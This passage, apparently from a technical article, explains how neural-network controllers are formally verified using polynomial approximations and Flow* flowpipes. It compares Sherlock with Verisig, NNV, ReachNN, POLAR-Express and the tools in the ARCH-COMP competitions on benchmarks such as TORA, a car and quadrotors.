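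The stated goal was to prove that every state variable stays between −2 and 2 throughout the test. Systems that start with all variables between −0.9 and 0.9 are well inside these limits, so a fairly loose enclosure could be enough for them. The goal cannot apply to system 10, because the car starts with x₁ between 9.5 and 9.55 and x₂ between −4.5 and −4.45. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues instead require the car to reach, within 10 seconds, a target region in which x₁ is between −0.6 and 0.6, x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2, x₃ between −0.06 and 0.06, and x₄ between −0.3 and 0.3. They also set a stricter goal for system 7, whose three variables must all come within 0.032 of zero in 2 seconds, or four control steps. An enclosure wider than 0.064 in any variable would be too loose to prove this.

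### The quadrotor

In the quadrotor test, the method ran on a system with 17 state variables, but from a very small set of starting states. Nine variables start in intervals of width 0.01, and the other eight start at exact values. Dutta and colleagues set out to enclose the states over 10 seconds, using Taylor models of order 5 and time steps of 0.01 seconds. They report a maximum error of 0.00018 in the piecewise linear approximations, but no running time.

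The network's task was also narrower than the number of variables suggests, because it sets only one input, which acts on the vertical acceleration. Fixed linear feedback terms in the equations damp the rotation. The range from −2 to 2 cannot be the safety property here either, since the height starts at 9. The test is best read as showing that the computation can handle many variables when the set of states is small. It provides little evidence about larger starting boxes, where the fit would be worse and Flow* would have to account for more error.

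### Training and verifying controllers

The 2019 tests used a TORA controller trained with a method the group had published a year earlier. Dutta, Jha and colleagues described it in *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018), which combined training with verification. They first simulated a system's differential equations and trained one network to predict its next state. They then chained several copies of this network with a controller network, and trained the controller by gradient descent to minimise a cost over the predicted steps. The cost penalises large control inputs and states outside a target region. Model predictive control uses the same cost function, but here the network learns to minimise it directly, without a demonstrator to imitate.

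The 2018 verification avoided losing the connection between state and control in another way. The model of the physical system and the controller were both ReLU networks, so together they formed one larger ReLU network, and Sherlock could bound the next state directly. In the toy system, this is like bounding x − 0.5x as a single expression instead of adding separate intervals for x and u. After each step, or after several steps taken together, Sherlock enclosed the states in a polyhedron whose faces had fixed directions.

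Dutta and colleagues tested this on seven systems. Proving that a system reaches its target region and stays there took from about 10 seconds to almost three hours on a server with 24 cores. But the proofs apply to the learned model of the physical system, which may differ from the differential equations, and only at the model's discrete time steps. The polynomial rules removed both restrictions, because Flow* works directly with the differential equations and its flowpipes cover every instant.

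The 2018 work also had no way to turn a failed verification into new training examples. The two-page tool paper from 2019, which Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan wrote with Susmit Jha and Ashish Tiwari, adds one. Dutta and colleagues describe the following loop:

1. Train a controller and compute its reachable sets with Flow* and the polynomial rules.
2. If the sets overlap the unsafe states, search for a real trajectory that violates the requirement, using a method similar to gradient descent with random restarts.
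3. Add any such trajectories to the training data, retrain the controller and verify it again.

The loop ends when a controller passes verification or when training fails to produce one that meets the requirements. The second step keeps false alarms out of the training data, but its search may find no violation while the overlap remains. There is then no proof and no new training example, and the paper does not explain how to proceed. A natural response would be to compute a tighter enclosure, for instance by dividing the starting box.

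Every retraining changes the network, so the old rules no longer apply and the whole verification has to run again. In the 2019 tests, verification took less than a minute for nine of the ten systems, so rerunning it is practical for them. System 10 would need about 18 minutes each time.

The tool paper gives no separate results for retraining. It reports that the group computed reachable sets for the same 11 benchmarks and verified their behaviour, but not how many controllers initially failed, how many rounds of retraining they needed or whether retraining introduced new violations. The retraining loop is therefore plausible, but there is no published evidence of how well it works, whereas the benchmark results support the reachability method.

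Dutta and colleagues intend it to make verification part of controller design, so that a failed proof helps improve the next version. This extends Sherlock well beyond its original task of bounding a network's outputs. In a separate 2019 survey of the tool, also titled *Sherlock*, they describe range analysis, the 2018 verification method and an artificial pancreas, but not the polynomial rules. In the artificial pancreas, a network predicts a patient's blood glucose an hour ahead, and Sherlock's techniques help choose insulin doses that keep the prediction within a safe range.

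## How does the method compare with its rivals, and where does it fail?

Dutta and colleagues say their method has difficulty with large sets of starting states and with trajectories that move apart before they come together. Both make the current set of states wide. A wider set usually contains more of the network's kinks, so the polynomial fits less well, and Flow* may not find a remainder that it can prove valid.

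### Wide sets and the cost of cutting them

Cutting the starting set into smaller boxes and analysing each one separately improves the fit, but halving every side of a box in 12 variables produces 4,096 boxes.

Cutting the starting set along only the variables that matter most greatly reduces the work, and the boxes can be analysed in parallel, but the analysis can still be slow. One benchmark in the 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools, is a quadrotor with 12 state variables, six of which start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the tool CROWN-Reach cut this set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only from a set with sides a hundred times shorter. The difficulty depends on the method as well as the set, since a third tool, CORA, verified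 the full set in 33 seconds.

Trajectories that first move apart can make the computed enclosure much too wide, even when the starting set is small. In an invented example, the true set doubles in width at each of five control steps and then halves at each of the next five, ending as wide as it began. If the error of the fit adds 20% of the current width at every step, the enclosure's width is multiplied by 2.2 at each of the first five steps and by 0.7 at each of the next five. The enclosure peaks at 52 times its original width, compared with 32 for the true set, and ends almost nine times as wide as the true set.

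A nonlinear differential equation makes the peak worse, since the remainder in Flow* typically grows faster than the width of the set. If Flow* fails at the peak, the later convergence doesn't help. Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes helps here too, but they have to be small enough for Flow* to get through the peak, not just the start.

### Finite time and rounding errors

Each proof covers only a fixed period, such as 20 seconds for TORA. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues noted in 2019 that the same was true of every tool in the first ARCH-COMP comparison of neural-network controllers. They suggested checking whether the computed sets reach a fixed point, which none of the tools did. If all the states at the end of some control step lie inside the set from an earlier step, the flowpipes already contain every later state, and the proof holds for all time.

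The error interval of a polynomial rule is valid only if the MILP solver's answer is right, but these solvers ordinarily use floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits. In this arithmetic 10¹⁶ + 1 equals 10¹⁶, so for a network with enormous weights the solver could compute an output of 0 when the true output is 1. Interval arithmetic can guard against this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but standard MILP solvers don't round this way.

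Solvers also tolerate small violations of the constraints. This alone is safe, because it adds outputs that the network cannot produce, so the computed maximum can only be too high. But a rounding error could make the solver discard the part of the search that contains the true maximum. The bound would then be too low, and the flowpipes could miss real states.

Solver tolerances probably have little effect for ordinary controllers. They are typically around 10⁻⁶, while the largest error bounds in the 2019 tests ranged from 0.000068 to 0.66. Widening each error interval by a small margin would cover errors of this size, but a strict proof would also need a bound on the solver's rounding error.

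### Verisig, NNV and ReachNN

Three other tools from 2019 dealt with the same problem in different ways. Verisig turns the network itself into differential equations. It uses the fact that the sigmoid activation function, σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ). If y starts at 1/2 and follows

dy/dt = v·y·(1 − y),

then y equals σ(v) after one unit of time. A similar equation works for the function tanh. Verisig converts the whole network in this way, joins it to the physical system and gives the result to Flow*.

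The conversion is exact, so it introduces no fitting error. However, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) point out in *ReachNN* that the resulting model can be prohibitively large, and that the conversion excludes ReLU networks because ReLU is not differentiable. Sherlock handled only ReLU at the time, so the two tools could not be compared directly on the same controller.

NNV uses star sets, each of which consists of a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, where the weights obey linear constraints. A linear layer maps one star set exactly to another, and a ReLU neuron whose input changes sign within the set splits it in two. NNV can therefore compute the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network, but the number of pieces can become very large. It relies on CORA for nonlinear differential equations. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, class NNV with the tools that enclose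 only the range of possible states and do not express each state as a function of the starting state.

ReachNN is the closest relative of the 2019 method, and Xin Chen is an author of both. It too replaces the network by a polynomial with an error interval and passes this to Flow*, but it uses a Bernstein polynomial. For a network F with one input, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

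B(x) = Σ F(k/d)·C(d, k)·xᵏ·(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, d,

where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. Computing it only requires running the network at d + 1 evenly spaced points.

To bound the error, ReachNN needs a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. It divides the box of states into cells, measures the error at the centre of each cell and adds L times the cell's diagonal. This sum bounds the error throughout the cell because the network and the polynomial can each change by at most L times half the diagonal between the centre and any other point. The method works for any activation function with a known Lipschitz constant and needs no MILP solver.

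The drawback is that the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. For a box with sides of length w in m variables, keeping the added term below δ takes about L·w·√m/δ cells along each axis. With L = 1, w = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the box needs 225 cells for two variables, 160,000 for four and more than 10¹⁸ for twelve.

Huang and colleagues tested Sherlock, ReachNN and Verisig on six systems, all on the same desktop computer. With ReLU controllers, Sherlock and ReachNN both verified all six, but Sherlock took 3 to 139 seconds and ReachNN took 128 to 7,842. ReachNN also verified 10 of 18 controllers that Sherlock could not handle. Of those 18, 12 used only sigmoid or only tanh, and ReachNN and Verisig verified six each. On the four that both verified, Verisig took 7 to 27 seconds and ReachNN took 244 to 1,481. Of the three tools, only ReachNN could analyse the other six controllers,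 which mixed activation functions, and it verified four of them.

Huang and colleagues object that the 2019 method applies only to ReLU networks. The objection is fair to the tool as it stood, but the method itself can be extended, as Dutta and colleagues had remarked, by replacing other activation functions with piecewise linear ones. The extension would take a lot of computation, though. Eight straight pieces approximate the sigmoid between −4 and 4 to within about 0.012, but a straightforward encoding then needs eight 0-or-1 variables per neuron instead of one, or 2,400 for a network with 300 neurons. Later layers can also amplify the approximation error.

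### The first competition

Three of the five benchmarks in the 2019 competition (system 7, TORA and the car) came from the tests by Dutta and colleagues. Dutta also co-wrote the competition report. On a 2.5 GHz machine with 8 GB of memory, Sherlock took 41 seconds for system 7, 19.2 for TORA and 329.3 for the car.

In the fourth benchmark, a car with adaptive cruise control must keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes. Sherlock took less than 4 seconds with a rule of degree 1. But in this run the car ahead could start only between positions 90 and 91, while the benchmark allows 90 to 110, so covering the whole range would take about 20 such runs.

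Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list no Sherlock result for the fifth benchmark, a cart that must balance a pole, and give no reason. The controller is a likely cause. Its network computes two scores, and the cart receives a push of +10 or −10 depending on which is higher. If the current set contains states that lead to each decision, the input jumps by 20 between neighbouring states. Any polynomial approximation is continuous, so its error must reach at least 10 near the jump, whatever its degree.

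The other tools had trouble with the cart as well. NNV produced no result because of the jump. Verisig followed both decisions separately, but the number of possible paths grew exponentially. It covered only the first half-second, and its developers had to cut the starting set into 100 pieces to get that far. Each piece took about 16 minutes on average.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not rank the tools, because the problems were so diverse and this was the category's first year. The teams also used their own machines, and Verisig's developers had to retrain the controllers with tanh. Their report warns that the choice of benchmarks may favour some tools, a particular concern for Sherlock because of where three of the five benchmarks came from. NNV had no result for system 7, on which CORA ran out of memory. NNV also had no result for the car, because it allowed only one control input at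 the time.

### Taylor models through the layers

Wang and colleagues argue that approximating a network as a whole requires sampling its input space, so such techniques "cannot handle systems with more than a few dimensions". They cite ReachNN, its successor ReachNN* and the 2019 paper by Dutta and colleagues as examples of this approach.

The objection fits ReachNN well, since its error bound depends on a grid of cells. It fits the 2019 method less well, because that method uses samples only to fit the polynomial, not to bound its error. A quadratic in 12 variables has just 91 coefficients, so the number of samples need not grow exponentially. The quadrotor test, with 17 state variables, also contradicts the objection taken literally, but it started from a very small set. The method probably still can't handle a wide set in many dimensions, because the piecewise linear model then needs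 more boxes and more neurons can switch on or off.

POLAR-Express, an improved version of a 2022 tool called POLAR, avoids sampling the state space:

1. Start with a Taylor model of the current states.
2. Multiply by the weights of the first layer and add the constants. This gives a Taylor model of each neuron's weighted sum.
3. Replace each activation function by a polynomial with an error interval, valid on the range of that sum, and substitute the Taylor model into it.
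4. Repeat for the remaining layers.

The result expresses the control input in the same symbols as the starting state, just as a polynomial rule does after substitution. Each approximation involves a function of only one variable, however many state variables the system has.

For a ReLU neuron that can switch, POLAR-Express uses a Bernstein polynomial p. The polynomial never lies below the ReLU function, and the gap between them is largest at zero, so p − p(0)/2 is always within p(0)/2 of the ReLU function. On the interval from −1 to 1 with degree 2, p is (x + 1)²/4 and the error interval is 0.25 wide. In the earlier example, regression and MILP gave a certified width of 0.158 for the same neuron. POLAR-Express is thus less precise on a single neuron, but it gets its bound from one evaluation instead of an optimisation. Errors from different layers still add up, which the tool limits by keeping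 them as symbols for as long as possible, much as Flow* does across time steps.

The speed difference is large. The table gives times for ReLU controllers on the six systems from the ReachNN tests, using Huang and colleagues' numbering. The sixth system has TORA's equations but a smaller controller.

| System | State variables | Sherlock (s) | ReachNN (s) | POLAR-Express, one thread (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
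| 1 | 2 | 41 | 3,184 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 128 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2 | 139 | 982 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 3 | 19 | 396 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 5,487 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 4 | 33 | 7,842 | 0.10 |

On systems 1, 3 and 6, where both papers use the same starting boxes and targets, POLAR-Express was 120 to 330 times as fast as Sherlock had been. Wang and colleagues did not run Sherlock themselves, but their processor had fewer cores and a lower clock speed, so hardware does not explain the difference. They changed the targets for systems 4 and 5, so this comparison leaves those systems out.

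Wang and colleagues' tests also bear on the central claim of the 2019 paper. As a baseline, they combined Flow* with α,β-CROWN, a much newer tool for range analysis. The same kind of direct combination had failed in 2019, and this one verified none of the 29 cases in their main table, although it disproved two. NNV also verified none. But CORA, which they also class as a range-only tool, verified most of them. Intervals remain inadequate, but a tool that uses more flexible shapes can succeed without a formula that expresses the controller's output in terms of the starting state.

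The hardest case was a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a sigmoid controller. POLAR-Express was the only tool to verify it, taking just under 9 minutes with 12 threads. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that current techniques scale poorly to many dimensions. Chen, who helped to develop whole-network approximation, is also an author of this paper, which criticizes that approach.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

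Sherlock did not take part in either of the two most recent competitions, nor did ReachNN, Verisig or POLAR-Express. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV as participants. All but NNV returned in 2026. TORA and the car are still among the 12 benchmarks, and a newer navigation task reuses the car's equations.

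| Tool | TORA 2025 (s) | TORA 2026 (s) | Car 2025 (s) | Car 2026 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 9.7 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.8 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| JuliaReach | 232 | 65.6 | 16 | 7.1 |

These times are for TORA's original ReLU controller, for which immrax has no result. The tools now run on a shared server with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory, so their times compare only roughly with Sherlock's from 2019. For the car, whose requirement has not changed, the 2026 tools are 31 to 46 times as fast as Sherlock was.

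The comparison on TORA is more mixed. The requirement is now easier, since the variables may range from −2 to 2, whereas in 2019 they had to stay between −1 and 1. Even so, JuliaReach takes more than three times as long as Sherlock did, because it has to cut the starting box into 240 pieces to be precise enough. CROWN-Reach cuts it into 12. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues mention no such cutting for Sherlock's 2019 run, which suggests that the polynomial rules were unusually precise on this system.

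CROWN-Reach is also the closest to the 2019 design. It bounds the network's output above and below with linear functions that are valid on the current set, and combines them symbolically with Flow*'s Taylor models. These functions are in effect rules of degree 1. The tool obtains them by passing bounds through the network's layers, without regression or a MILP solver.

Some problems remain difficult after several generations of tools. Sasaki and colleagues report that no tool has verified the spacecraft docking benchmark, which they attribute to its nonlinear safety condition. The cart-pole benchmark no longer has a controller that jumps between two values, but the network acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds. CORA verified it only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each variable. No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons.

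### Taylor expansions on wide sets

The width limit that Xie and Alanwar found for Taylor expansions affects nearly all current tools, because they use these expansions for smooth functions. A Taylor series converges only up to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. Their example, 1/(1 + 25x²), is smooth for all real x but infinite at x = ±i/5, so its Taylor series at zero converges only within 0.2 of zero. On the interval from −1 to 1, a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the true range, while a Chebyshev enclosure of the same degree is 1.3 times as wide.

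The limit does not apply to the polynomial rules, since regression fits the whole set. Chebyshev polynomials would not bring the same rapid gains for ReLU networks, because they converge quickly only for smooth functions and a ReLU function has a kink. The smallest possible error in approximating max(x, 0) with a polynomial falls only in proportion to 1/degree. Raising the degree from 2 to 20 would reduce this error about ninefold, but it would also increase the number of coefficients for a polynomial in four variables from 15 to 10,626.

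The limit does apply to the other half of the method, where Flow* expands the differential equation, but its effect depends on the equation. Xie and Alanwar show that Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials give identical results when the equation is itself a polynomial, and that Chebyshev polynomials gain only a constant factor when the equation's functions have no singularities in the complex plane. Sines and cosines have none, so TORA and the car would benefit little from Chebyshev polynomials. A system with friction proportional to 1/(1 + x²), or a spacecraft under gravity that varies with distance, could run into the limit once its set of states became wide enough.
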